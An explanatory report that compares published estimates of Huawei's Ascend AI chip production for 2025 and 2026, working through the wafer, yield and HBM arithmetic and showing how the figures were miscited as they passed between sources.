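# Why published estimates of China's AI chip output disagree

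## How China makes AI chips without EUV, and the sum behind every estimate

China makes its own AI chips without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Export controls keep them out of the country. Huawei, a maker of phones and telecoms equipment, is the largest Chinese designer of AI chips, which it sells under the name Ascend. Neither Huawei nor its suppliers publish production counts, so outsiders have to estimate them. Their estimates for 2025 range from 200,000 chips to about 800,000.

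Analysts usually make a bottom-up estimate, which means they calculate the number of chips from inputs such as wafers, yield and memory rather than from sales or company statements. The arithmetic is short, but following it requires some idea of what an AI chip contains and who makes the parts.

### From wafer to finished chip

A chip factory starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon 300 millimetres across. Machines build circuits on it layer by layer, repeating one rectangular design over the whole disc, which the factory then cuts into rectangles called dies. The gross die count is the number of dies that fit on a wafer, working or not, and the die yield is the share that work well enough to use. Analysts measure a factory's size in wafer starts per month, the number of wafers it begins processing each month.

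Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, points out that "chip" can mean either a single die or the whole packaged device. The packaged device is the useful meaning for counting, because one device may hold several dies.

The package also holds memory. A processor die needs a fast supply of data to do its arithmetic, and in most leading AI chips that data comes from high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Manufacturers make HBM by stacking dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. The stacks sit beside the processor on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon with dense copper wiring and no circuits of its own. Joining these parts is called packaging, and the share of assemblies that work is the packaging yield. A failure is expensive because the good dies and memory already attached are scrapped with the package. In the methodology for its dataset on chip components, Epoch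 AI puts the packaging yield at 95 to 99% for the most mature process at TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the world's advanced processors.

Huawei designs the Ascend line through its subsidiary HiSilicon. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes processor dies for Huawei and other customers. According to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), SMIC handled all of Huawei's high-volume domestic production as of September 2025, though Huawei was building its own factories. TSMC made Huawei's best processors until US controls ended that trade in late 2020. Huawei later got Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of the controls, and any count should list those dies separately. The main domestic prospect for memory is CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker. According to Epoch AI, CXMT's HBM output at the start of 2026 was still too small for hundreds of thousands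 of Ascend chips. Huawei's leading chip of 2025, the 910C, used HBM from the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix.

### Printing fine lines without EUV

Lithography machines, or scanners, shine light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Etching then cuts the pattern into the layer beneath. Shorter wavelengths print finer lines. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, but the best scanners that Chinese chipmakers can use in volume are immersion DUV machines, which use 193-nanometre deep ultraviolet light. These machines hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image.

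A 193-nanometre scanner cannot print the finest layers of a modern processor in a single exposure, so chipmakers use multipatterning, which splits one layer across several exposures. One common variety multiplies the lines in a coarse pattern. The scanner prints widely spaced ridges, and the factory coats them with a thin film, etches the film away everywhere except on the sides of the ridges, and then removes the ridges. This leaves two thin walls for each ridge, so the lines are twice as dense as the scanner could print. Repeating these steps gives four lines for each original ridge. Further exposures trim the lines to match the circuit design.

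Before EUV machines were introduced, engineers disagreed about how far chipmakers could go without them. ASML, the Dutch company that makes and sells the machines, claimed that some layers of a 7-nanometre chip might otherwise need patterning as many as 13 times. Shortly before, Mark Bohr of Intel had said that 7 nm was "doable in my opinion without EUV", according to the same report by eeNews Europe. ("7 nm" is the name of a generation of manufacturing processes; no single feature on the chip has to be that size.) Bohr turned out to be right. TSMC and Intel both went on to make 7 nm products with immersion DUV alone, as James recalled in *China’s SMIC Plays 7 nm Card* after his firm, TechInsights, took apart a Huawei phone and found a 7 nm processor from SMIC. He added that this method has longer cycle times and probably lower yields.

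Longer cycle times limit how many wafers a factory can process. A scanner can make only so many exposures in a month, and multipatterning uses several on a layer that EUV could print in one. *Extreme UV Keeps Pace with Moores Law*, a trade article written before 7 nm production began, estimated that multipatterning could require up to twice as many exposures for a leading-edge process. Suppose a factory's scanners can make a million exposures a month. At 40 exposures per wafer, the factory can process 25,000 wafers; at 50, it can process 20,000. It can buy more scanners if export controls allow the sale. As of September 2025, the controls still let ASML ship the NXT:1980, an immersion model capable of 7 nm work, to China and even to some SMIC sites, as Patel and colleagues noted.

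Extra exposures lower yield because each one has to line up with the ones before it to within a few nanometres, and each extra round of coating and etching can leave a particle or a misplaced edge that ruins a circuit. Larger dies suffer more because each is more likely to contain a defect. If 73 fatal defects are scattered at random over a wafer, about 40% of the dies will have none when the wafer carries 80 large dies, compared with about 83% when it carries 400 small ones. AI processors have some of the largest dies anyone makes, so a process with tolerable yield for phone processors can have poor yield for Ascends.

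The most detailed public account of SMIC's current manufacturing is Ahmad and Wagner (2026), *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* They cut through a Huawei phone processor made on N+3, SMIC's newest process, and measured the spacing of its lines under an electron microscope. The finest wiring repeats every 32.5 nanometres, which is too tight for pattern doubling but consistent with quadrupling. On TSMC's comparable N6 process, the same layer repeats about every 40 nanometres, so doubling is enough. The two processes have similar transistor densities (113 million per square millimetre for SMIC, 108 million for TSMC), but SMIC's needs more masks and tighter alignment, which makes it more expensive.

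The teardown should be applied to AI chips with caution. Its patterning steps are inferred from line spacings in a handful of cuts, and it contains no yield figure. It also covers a newer process than the one used for the 910 series. On N+2, the process before N+3, the lines in the same wiring layer repeated about every 40 nanometres, so Huawei's newer products, including the Ascend 950 of 2026, need the most patterning.

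### The Ascend 910B and 910C

The 910B is one of two chips that account for most of the Ascends in estimates for 2024 and 2025. It has one processor die of about 665 square millimetres and four HBM stacks, according to a Tom's Hardware report relayed by TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm. Each stack holds 16 gigabytes, so the chip has 64 gigabytes of HBM.

The 910C is close to two 910Bs in one package, according to xpu.pub's *Huawei Ascend 910* (2025). Huawei engineers confirm the main points in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which describes a package with two identical processor dies that share eight memory stacks. That paper calls the chip the "Ascend 910", but a later company paper, *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025), identifies the chip in the same machine, Huawei's 384-chip CloudMatrix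 computer, as the 910C and also gives it two dies.

| | Processor dies | HBM stacks | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | 1 | 4 | 64 GB |
| Ascend 910C | 2 | 8 | 128 GB |

The Ascend 910B and 910C can use the same die, and both use four memory stacks per die. The same supply of dies and memory therefore makes twice as many 910Bs as 910Cs, with the same total computing hardware. A count of "Ascends" can therefore double or halve just because the mix of the two chips changes.

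### When the export controls took effect

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued the first broad rule in October 2022. It restricted China's ability to buy or manufacture certain high-end chips, so it covered chipmaking tools as well as finished chips. BIS updated the rule in October 2023 and April 2024.

Controls on memory came later, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* on 2 December 2024. It announced controls on HBM and 24 more types of manufacturing equipment. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* explains that the HBM restriction applies to China as a whole, not just to named companies. The restriction also covers certain HBM made outside the United States,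 which matters because Huawei's foreign stacks came from South Korea. The rules took effect on the day of the announcement, but BIS set a compliance date of 31 December for some of the controls.

Chinese firms could still import HBM legally for more than two years after the first chip and tool controls, and in the last few weeks they knew exactly when that would end. Any estimate for 2025 or 2026 has to include a guess at how much HBM they stored.

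### The production formula

With these parts in hand, the whole calculation fits in two lines:

```
good dies = (wafers × gross dies per wafer × die yield) + stockpiled dies

finished chips = packaging yield × the smaller of
    (good dies ÷ dies per chip) and (HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip)
```

"Wafers" here means only the wafers SMIC uses for Ascend dies. Stockpiled dies are the ones from TSMC, which Huawei can assemble later. They are added after the yield step because they are already finished. HBM stacks include both new production and stacks still in storage.

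For American chips, Epoch AI runs the processor half of this calculation backwards. Nvidia and AMD report revenue, so Epoch uses it to estimate how many chips they sold, then divides by yield and dies per wafer to get the number of wafers used. Huawei's chip output is unknown, so an estimate has to start from the number of wafers, which isn't public either.

Suppose, for example, that SMIC processes 1,000 wafers for the 910C, each with 80 gross dies. (Dividing the wafer's area by the die's 665 square millimetres gives 106, but rectangular dies don't fill a circle, and the edge is unusable.) At a 40% die yield, the wafers produce 32,000 good dies, or 16,000 pairs. Each chip uses one pair and eight stacks of HBM, so Huawei needs 128,000 stacks to use them all. If it has that many, and assuming for now that every package works, it finishes 16,000 chips.

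Now halve the memory to 64,000 stacks. There is enough for 8,000 chips, and 8,000 is the answer, however many dies are waiting.

| Die yield | HBM stacks | Pairs of good dies | Sets of eight stacks | Finished chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 128,000 | 16,000 | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| 40% | 64,000 | 16,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| 60% | 64,000 | 24,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| 20% | 64,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |

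Memory is the binding constraint in this case, the scarcest input, which alone sets how many chips Huawei can finish. Raising the die yield from 40% to 60% would add 16,000 unused dies but no finished chips, and the yield could drop to 20% before output fell. More wafers or a bigger stockpile of dies would not help either. Switching to the 910B would raise the count to 16,000, but only because each 910B is equivalent to half of the chip it would replace.

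Packaging yield is the exception because it multiplies whichever side is smaller. Epoch AI assumed a yield of 80% for Huawei's 910-series production. At that rate, the 8,000 assemblies in the memory-limited case become 6,400 working chips, compared with 7,200 at 90%.

The effect of an input error depends on whether processor dies or memory limits output. When dies are scarce, errors in the processor inputs multiply. If an analyst sets wafers, gross dies and die yield each 20% too high, and there is no stockpile of dies to dilute the error, the estimate will be 73% too high. When memory is scarce, the same three errors may change nothing, while a 20% error in the number of memory stacks makes the estimate wrong by 20%. Two analysts can therefore disagree widely about SMIC's yield and still publish the same number of chips if memory is the limit, or agree about SMIC and publish very different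 numbers because they disagree about memory.

The formula has no dates, and adding them takes judgement. Dies left over from one year are added to the stockpile for the next. Production also takes time. In its model of Huawei's output, Epoch AI allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing an Ascend, so some of the memory that CXMT starts in the autumn belongs in the following year's total.

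The memory limit applies only to chips that use HBM. One version of the Ascend 950 probably does not use HBM, so its output must be counted separately.

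## Settle what each estimate counts

The two best-known figures for Huawei's output in 2025 differ by a factor of four, and they count different things. In June 2025 a US official put capacity at no more than 200,000 Ascend chips, without saying where the processor dies came from. Three months later the research firm SemiAnalysis put shipments at 805,000, including chips with dies from Taiwan. Most of the other published figures are similarly hard to compare. Converting them to the same unit and limiting them to the same chips removes only part of the disagreement.

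### Who published what, and what they were arguing for

Zafar's *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most* quotes Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who runs BIS, as telling a House subcommittee that Huawei's capacity would be "at or below 200,000". A low number reflects well on the export controls that Kessler's office enforces, though he also warned the subcommittee against taking "too much comfort" from it. By December, other US officials thought Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Tom's Hardware. The Trump administration had just approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, and a strong Huawei helped to justify that decision.

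Patel and colleagues produced the SemiAnalysis figure from a model of dies and memory. They estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. They expected the number of 910Cs to fall to between 250,000 and 300,000 in 2026 because foreign HBM would run out. They called the 200,000 figure "significantly off the mark". They also wanted Washington to tighten its controls on memory.

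Later that month Bloomberg, citing unnamed people, reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double the 2025 level (the full report is in Gulf News, *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*). For the whole Ascend line, Huawei planned up to 1.6 million dies, compared with up to 1 million in 2025.

Two think tanks used figures like these to argue against selling American chips to China. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), opposed sales of the B30A, a chip that Nvidia was designing for the Chinese market. It compiled five estimates of Huawei's 2025 output, from SemiAnalysis, the brokerage Bernstein, Bloomberg, the Financial Times and the Commerce Department, and converted them into B300-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's flagship B300 chips that would provide the same computing power.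 *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which McGuire wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) in December 2025, opposed the H200 sales. McGuire had earlier helped design the US chip controls as a government official. His figures are scenarios chosen to show that Huawei would trail Nvidia even if it made far more chips than he expected.

Nvidia, by contrast, warned the US government in a 2025 report that Huawei's sales would soar if Nvidia stayed shut out of China. According to The Wire China, which reviewed the report, Nvidia put Huawei's 2024 sales at 200,000 to 450,000 AI chips and expected 1 million for 2025. Nvidia drew on outside groups, including SemiAnalysis, Bernstein and Morgan Stanley, and did no modelling of its own.

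Epoch AI published the newest of the main estimates in 2026. It put Huawei's output at 800,000 chips for 2025 and gave a median estimate of 1.5 million for 2026. Epoch noted that, according to the Wall Street Journal, Huawei itself also expected 1.5 million for 2026.

An author's policy position is a poor predictor of its estimate. SemiAnalysis wanted stricter export controls and Nvidia wanted looser ones, but both gave high figures for 2025. Epoch's 1.5 million is several times the SemiAnalysis figure for 2026, yet Epoch concluded that Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia that year. The incentives are a reason to check how each figure was calculated, and the table below begins that check.

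| Source and date | Year covered | Number | What it counts | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler, June 2025, quoted by Zafar | 2025 | at most 200,000 | Huawei's capacity for Ascend chips; origin of dies not stated | Official assessment, method unpublished |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 2025 | 805,000 | Ascend chips shipped, with dies from SMIC and TSMC | Model |
| | 2026 | 250,000–300,000 | 910Cs that Chinese-made HBM could support | Model |
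| Bloomberg, September 2025, in Gulf News | 2025 | about 300,000 910Cs; up to 1 million dies | Huawei's output, including dies in inventory | Company plan, unnamed sources |
| | 2026 | 600,000 910Cs; up to 1.6 million dies | The same | Company plan, unnamed sources |
| IFP, October 2025 | 2025 | 40,000–146,000 | Huawei's output in B300-equivalents | Compilation of five estimates |
| | 2026 | 62,000–160,000 | The same | Compilation |
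| McGuire, December 2025 | 2025 | 400,000 or 800,000 | 910Cs | Median and high scenarios |
| | 2026 | 1 million or 2 million | 910Cs and 950s, half of each | Median and high scenarios |
| | 2027 | 2 million or 4 million | 950s | Median and high scenarios |
| US officials, December 2025, in Tom's Hardware | 2026 | "a few million" | 910Cs that Huawei could make | Official view, method unpublished |
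| Nvidia, 2025, in The Wire China | 2025 | 1 million | AI chips sold by Huawei | Compilation |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 2025 | 800,000 | Ascend chips produced | Estimate |
| | 2026 | 1.5 million (median) | Ascend chips produced, half of them without HBM | Model of memory supply |
| Wall Street Journal, cited by Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million | Ascend chips Huawei expects to ship | Company expectation |

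The Bernstein and Morgan Stanley estimates in the table come only from other people's compilations. IFP's range limits Bernstein's figure, but only loosely. IFP treats 275,000 910Cs as 55,000 B300-equivalents, a ratio of five to one, so the bottom of its 2025 range equals 200,000 910Cs, the Commerce Department's number. The top is the SemiAnalysis estimate of 653,000 910Cs and 152,000 910Bs, which comes to 146,000 B300-equivalents when each 910B counts as half a 910C. Bernstein's estimate for Huawei must therefore be between the equivalent of 200,000 and 730,000 910Cs.

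### Dies, chips and kinds of chip

Bloomberg's estimate of about 300,000 for 2025 covers only the Ascend 910C, which has two dies, and leaves out the single-die 910B. SemiAnalysis's 805,000 covers all Ascends. Making 300,000 910Cs would use 600,000 dies. If Huawei had a million dies that year and put the other 400,000 into 910Bs, it would finish 700,000 Ascends in all. The same arithmetic can be done in reverse from SemiAnalysis's total, assuming that every Ascend other than a 910C was a 910B.

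| Estimate for 2025 | 910Cs | All Ascends | Dies used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg | 300,000 | up to 700,000 | up to 1,000,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | 653,000 | 805,000 | 1,458,000 |

The estimates of 300,000 and 805,000 differ by a factor of 2.7, but by a factor of only about 1.5 when both are counted in dies. They still disagree, possibly by more than that, because Bloomberg's figure of one million dies is an upper limit.

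The 1.6 million dies for 2026 make 700,000 chips, less than half of Epoch's 1.5 million, even though the two totals look similar. Bloomberg's sources divided the dies between 600,000 910Cs, with two dies each, and 100,000 units of a successor, with four each.

That difference comes mostly from one product. Epoch's 1.5 million chips include 750,000 units of the 950PR, the version of the Ascend 950 that probably lacks HBM, and Bloomberg's two products do not seem to include it. Without it, Epoch's total is 750,000 chips and Bloomberg's is 700,000. The totals are close partly by luck, because the mix of products differs. Epoch expects 430,000 910Cs, while Huawei reportedly planned 600,000. The two estimates can't be compared by number of dies either, because the Ascend 950's dies are only about 400 square millimetres each.

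The widest gap for 2026 is between Epoch's 1.5 million and the 250,000 to 300,000 from Patel and colleagues. Their figure covers only the chips that Chinese-made HBM could support, assuming no smuggling. Epoch estimates about 240,000 chips in that category, although it counts a different chip model with a different amount of memory. The two estimates are therefore close on domestic HBM but differ on foreign HBM. Patel and colleagues expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025, while Epoch estimates that stockpiled and smuggled HBM will be enough for about 510,000 more chips in 2026.

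Counting dies as chips also inflates accounts of the die stockpile from TSMC. Nvidia's report, citing Reuters, described it as 2 to 3 million AI chips, but these were dies. Patel and colleagues put the total at more than 2.9 million dies, enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs if none failed in assembly. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* reports a lower figure from CSIS, whose government sources spoke of more than 2 million dies. Two million dies make a million pairs, so the 750,000 presumably allows for losses in packaging. That figure is easy to mistake for an annual estimate, since those are about 800,000, but it is the total from a stockpile that Huawei could use up over several years.

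### Capacity, production, sales and plans

"Capacity" can mean the number of chips that the supply of dies allows or the number that can be finished with the available HBM. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, but they forecast only 805,000 finished Ascends because there was too little HBM for the rest. (Elsewhere in the same article they say that enough HBM would have raised the total to 1,175,000, which is hard to square with the almost 1.5 million that the dies would allow.) For 2026, they estimated about 300,000 910Cs with the HBM they expected, and more than 5 million if HBM were no limit. An official who says that Huawei has the capacity for some number of chips could mean either.

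Sales can be lower than production even when every chip has a user. According to Gulf News, Huawei told customers it was ready to sell 200,000 910Cs by the end of 2025. It reserved about 100,000 more for its own cloud unit and possibly for state-linked projects. A count of chips sold to outside customers would miss about a third of these 910Cs.

Bloomberg's numbers are also plans, and they include Huawei's internal estimates of its yields. Companies sometimes miss such targets, and Huawei has a reason to persuade customers that it can deliver. But Bloomberg's sources called yields underwhelming and said it was unrealistic to expect Chinese companies to triple their overall chip production in 2026, as some reports had claimed, so they do not seem to be promoting the industry.

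Epoch's estimate of 1.5 million matches the Wall Street Journal's report, but the two are not fully independent. Half of Epoch's total, 750,000 950PRs, comes from a Tom's Hardware report of what Huawei planned to ship. The Wall Street Journal also reported Huawei's expectations, so some agreement is natural. The match is still some evidence for Epoch's estimate, because Epoch estimated the other half from memory supplies.

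### Made in China, or assembled there

None of the 2025 totals measures how many Ascends China could have made without TSMC. The SemiAnalysis figure includes dies from both SMIC and TSMC, and Bloomberg's includes dies in inventory. The chips that Patel and colleagues count for 2024 and 2025 would use at most about 2.2 million dies, not counting packaging losses, which is fewer than the 2.9 million Huawei obtained from TSMC. Their totals would therefore be possible even if SMIC had made no Ascend dies, although they believed it was already making them in large numbers.

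IFP noted that analysts generally modelled factory capacity, and that every known teardown of Huawei's AI chips had found TSMC dies and Korean HBM. McGuire went further and suggested that nearly all 910Bs and 910Cs, or even all of them, might contain TSMC dies. The teardowns only partly support him, because they prove where the parts came from in just a few chips, and a company with a stockpile of foreign parts would naturally use those first.

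Nvidia's report mixes the two counts. It estimated that Huawei would sell 1 million chips in 2025 and that SMIC would have made just over 700,000 910Cs in total by the end of 2026. Both figures can be true if many of the chips sold were 910Bs or contained TSMC dies, but only the 700,000 measures Chinese manufacturing. Lennart Heim, a chip policy researcher, told The Wire China that the stockpile of TSMC dies counted against Nvidia's case, because a company able to make that many dies at home would not have gone to TSMC. That is a good argument about 2023 and 2024, when TSMC made the dies, but a weaker one about 2026, because SMIC had two more years to expand.

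Most of the figures cover Huawei alone. According to IFP, Bernstein estimated that all other Chinese designers together produced half as much as Huawei in 2025, which would make China's total 50% higher than Huawei's. IFP applied the same ratio to 2026, multiplying the average of its two Huawei forecasts by 1.5 to get 167,000 B300-equivalents for the whole country.

The choice of unit also affects how much Cambricon, another Chinese designer, adds to the total. McGuire noted that the company hoped to sell 300,000 chips in 2026. Adding that many to his high scenario of 800,000 910Cs in 2025 would raise the chip count by 37% but the computing power by only 12%.

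### Kessler's 200,000

The number first came up in the Senate on 4 June 2025, eight days before Kessler testified (Rev transcript, *Lutnick Testifies on Budget Request*). Senator Chris Coons asked Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, how American production of advanced chips compared with China's. Lutnick said that the United States was making 200,000 wafers. He then called a planned 1.2 million wafers "chips" and corrected himself. When Coons mentioned a Financial Times report that China was making fewer than 400,000 chips, Lutnick replied that it was "probably closer to 200,000".

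Within about a minute, the figure 200,000 was used for both American wafers and Chinese chips, although one wafer can carry dozens of AI processors. It is also unclear from the exchange which Chinese chips Lutnick meant. Wccftech quotes a Bloomberg report that took them to be advanced chips of the kind used to train AI or run smartphones. That reading cannot be right, because Huawei's phones alone use millions of advanced processors.

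At the House hearing on 12 June, Representative Bill Huizenga asked Kessler whether 200,000 was the government's formal estimate and whether it covered Huawei or all Chinese AI chips. Kessler answered both questions, describing an official assessment of Huawei's Ascend capacity in 2025. He said that Huawei would deliver "most or all" of the chips to companies in China. He did not explain how the government had reached the number, or say whether it counted 910Bs as well as 910Cs or included chips built from TSMC dies.

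Whether an estimate includes TSMC-made dies matters most, because converting between dies and chips cannot explain the gap between Kessler's figure and SemiAnalysis's. Even if all 200,000 of Kessler's chips were 910Cs, which use two dies each, they would need only 400,000 dies, while SemiAnalysis's figure is 1,458,000. If Kessler meant every Ascend chip that Huawei could assemble, his figure contradicts SemiAnalysis's and is well below the plans Bloomberg reported. If he meant only chips with Chinese-made dies, all three figures could be right.

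"Production capacity" is an odd way to describe a stockpile, which gives the narrower reading some support. But his reported words don't limit the figure to domestic dies. The figure also matches the 200,000 910Cs that Huawei reportedly offered to outside customers, though nothing shows that Commerce was using that number.

Others soon filled in what Kessler had left open. A Reuters report, reposted as *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*, kept the upper limit, saying Huawei could make "no more than 200,000". Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) gives "just 200,000", which reads like a forecast. In July, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) wrote to Lutnick that Kessler had estimated "about 200,000".

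The same committee, the House Select Committee on the CCP, made a bigger change in its letter of 25 August. It wrote that Commerce projected Huawei could "indigenously manufacture only up to 200,000" Ascends in 2025, and credited this to Lutnick's Senate testimony. Lutnick had not mentioned Huawei or Ascends at that point, and neither he nor Kessler is on record as using the word "indigenously". The committee may have known more about the assessment than the public did. Without evidence of that, the letter doesn't prove what Kessler's number covered, even though its version would best reconcile his number with SemiAnalysis's estimate.

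### From 200,000 to "a few million"

The estimate behind the H200 decision was at least ten times Kessler's, for a period only a year later. It was also more than three times the 600,000 910Cs that Huawei reportedly planned for 2026. The administration did not publish the analysis, and the figure reached the public through Bloomberg's anonymous sources.

The officials may have been thinking of dies and left out memory. Bloomberg wrote that Huawei "would be capable" of producing that many, and Patel and colleagues had calculated more than 5 million 910Cs for 2026 assuming unlimited HBM. If so, "a few million" was a defensible estimate of what SMIC's factories could supply but a very poor one of how many chips Huawei would finish. The officials may also have had intelligence that outside analysts lacked.

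The House Select Committee on the CCP challenged the figure within days. In a letter of 12 December, its chairman, John Moolenaar, argued that Huawei had depended on TSMC and Korean memory, and that it was unclear whether China could make the 910C at scale "or even at all". He asked Commerce to brief the committee on the evidence by 15 January 2026. Moolenaar opposed the sales, and he repeated the stockpile error by calling nearly three million dies "chips". But his request was fair, because policymakers could not rely on both official figures without knowing why they differed.

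Kessler returned to the House in July 2026, but the prepared statement, Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, deals mainly with enforcement, staffing and tariffs and has no figure for Huawei. When questions turned to American exports, Kessler said that very few H200s had reached China, although BIS had approved licences worth roughly $10 billion, according to Legis1, a service that covers Congress. FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026), which argues against the sales, gives a similar account. Neither account mentions a new estimate of Huawei's output, so Kessler's June 2025 assessment remains the clearest official number, though it covers a year that has ended.

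### Numbers that changed in citation

The most consequential error is in McGuire's CFR article, which says SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to finish only 200,000 to 300,000 AI chips in 2025 because of the HBM shortage. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis forecast 805,000 for 2025 and 250,000 to 300,000 for 2026, when the foreign memory would have run out. Unless McGuire had another SemiAnalysis publication in mind, he seems to have attributed the 2026 forecast to 2025. IFP had read the same estimate correctly in October, as a fall from 146,000 B300-equivalents in 2025 to 62,000 in 2026.

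McGuire also attributed an estimate of up to 1.5 million dies for 2025 to SemiAnalysis. In the SemiAnalysis article, roughly 1.5 million is the number of chips that SMIC's dies could support. Two-thirds of those chips were 910Cs, which have two dies each, so the total would be nearly 2.5 million dies. McGuire may instead have counted the dies in the 805,000 finished chips, which does come to about 1.5 million, but then the 200,000 to 300,000 figure beside it makes even less sense.

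The first mistake affected how McGuire labelled his scenarios. His aggressive case was 800,000 chips in 2025, which he called "double the highest public estimates", but SemiAnalysis had published almost exactly that number as its main forecast three months earlier. His median case of 400,000, which he described as matching the high end of public estimates, was about half that forecast.

His main conclusion still holds. He calculated that even 800,000 910Cs would amount to only about 5% of Nvidia's computing power in 2025, and that result does not depend on whether 800,000 was a likely number. The calculation slightly overstates Huawei's computing power because some of the 805,000 chips were 910Bs. Readers should not conclude from the article that 400,000 was the consensus.

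In June 2026 David Feith, a former US official who wanted stronger export controls, told a Senate committee that Huawei would produce 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents that year. *AI and the American Dream* (Feith 2026) attributed the range to IFP as its own estimate, but IFP had compiled it from two sources published nine months earlier, in September 2025. The low end came from SemiAnalysis's memory forecast, and the high end came from Bloomberg's report of Huawei's target.

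## Estimate the wafers available for AI chips

To estimate how many wafers SMIC uses for Ascend dies, analysts usually multiply the monthly capacity of its most advanced lines by the share they think goes to AI chips. Published capacity figures differ by more than a factor of two, and the assumed shares by more than a factor of four.

SMIC's own reports give only a loose upper limit on the wafers available for AI chips. According to AnySilicon, its factories had a total capacity equal to about 1.097 million 8-inch wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026. That is equivalent to about 490,000 of the 12-inch (300-millimetre) wafers used for AI chips, which have 2.25 times the area. The total includes both old and new processes, and the highest estimates of SMIC's advanced capacity for 2026 are about an eighth of it.

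### Where the capacity figures come from

The most widely repeated figures come from SemiAnalysis. In April 2025, *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) forecast that SMIC would have nearly 50,000 wafers a month of advanced capacity that year, across Shanghai, Shenzhen and Beijing. In September, Patel and colleagues forecast 45,000 by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They called this a conservative estimate for processes of 7 nm and below, which may be the only reason the 2025 figure fell.

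The investment bank Jefferies gave a similar estimate, but it may have taken the number from SemiAnalysis. In July 2025 China Daily (2025) reported a Jefferies estimate of "nearly 50,000" wafers a month in the same three cities, and SemiAnalysis had used almost the same words three months earlier. IFP also relied on SemiAnalysis when it calculated that the United States and its partners had 35 to 38 times China's advanced manufacturing capacity in 2025, adjusted for quality. IFP combined the SemiAnalysis figures with data from a market research firm that would be a useful check on them, but the firm's number isn't public.

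The lowest figure is from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. Its sources put China's output of relatively advanced chips at less than 20,000 wafers and its target at 100,000 in one to two years, according to Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (February 2026). Reuters did not say what period these wafer counts cover, but Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* treats them as wafer starts per month, the usual unit. The Tom's Hardware article also quotes a note from the bank UBS with a third set of figures.

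| Source | What it covers | 2025 | 2026 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, April 2025 | SMIC's advanced capacity | nearly 50,000 | | |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below | 45,000 at year-end | 60,000 | 80,000 in 2027 |
| Jefferies, in China Daily | SMIC's production | nearly 50,000 | | |
| UBS, in Tom's Hardware | Several "advanced" factories | 30,000–50,000 | 50,000–60,000 or more | 150,000–160,000 targeted for the end of 2027 |
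| Nikkei, in Reuters | China's output of relatively advanced chips | | under 20,000 in February | 100,000 targeted in one to two years |

The Financial Times gave growth rates without a starting level. It reported that SMIC planned to double its 7 nm capacity in 2026, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China aims to triple AI chip output, reducing Nvidia’s dependency* (2025). Doubling from 45,000 wafers a month would give 90,000, which is 50% more than SemiAnalysis expected. Doubling from Nikkei's figure would give fewer than 40,000.

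SMIC's guidance makes the higher result hard to believe. Its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, expected the whole company to add around 40,000 12-inch wafers a month during 2026, and Tom's Hardware noted that the increase would not necessarily go to advanced lines. Doubling advanced capacity from 45,000 wafers a month would require another 45,000, unless SMIC converted older lines. The increase of 15,000 that SemiAnalysis expected fits more easily within the guidance. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) also considered a doubling of wafer production, but as a possible part of a full Chinese commitment to chipmaking.

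### Why figures for the same factories differ

Nikkei's number is for output, while SemiAnalysis's is for capacity. A chipmaker can own machines that it can't yet use. Zhao told analysts that SMIC had bought some key equipment before the supporting tools, so the equipment might not "form production lines this year". An analyst who tracks machine deliveries could count those lines a year or more before they process a wafer.

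Idle equipment probably doesn't explain the whole gap. For both figures to be right, SMIC would have to be using less than 45% of its advanced capacity. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that the company used 93.7% of its total capacity in the second quarter of 2026. Older lines make up most of that total, so the advanced lines could be using less of theirs. But they didn't lack customers, as *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) described a shortage of 7 nm capacity in July. Unless technical problems were limiting production on the advanced lines, either the figure from Nikkei's sources was too low or SemiAnalysis's was too high.

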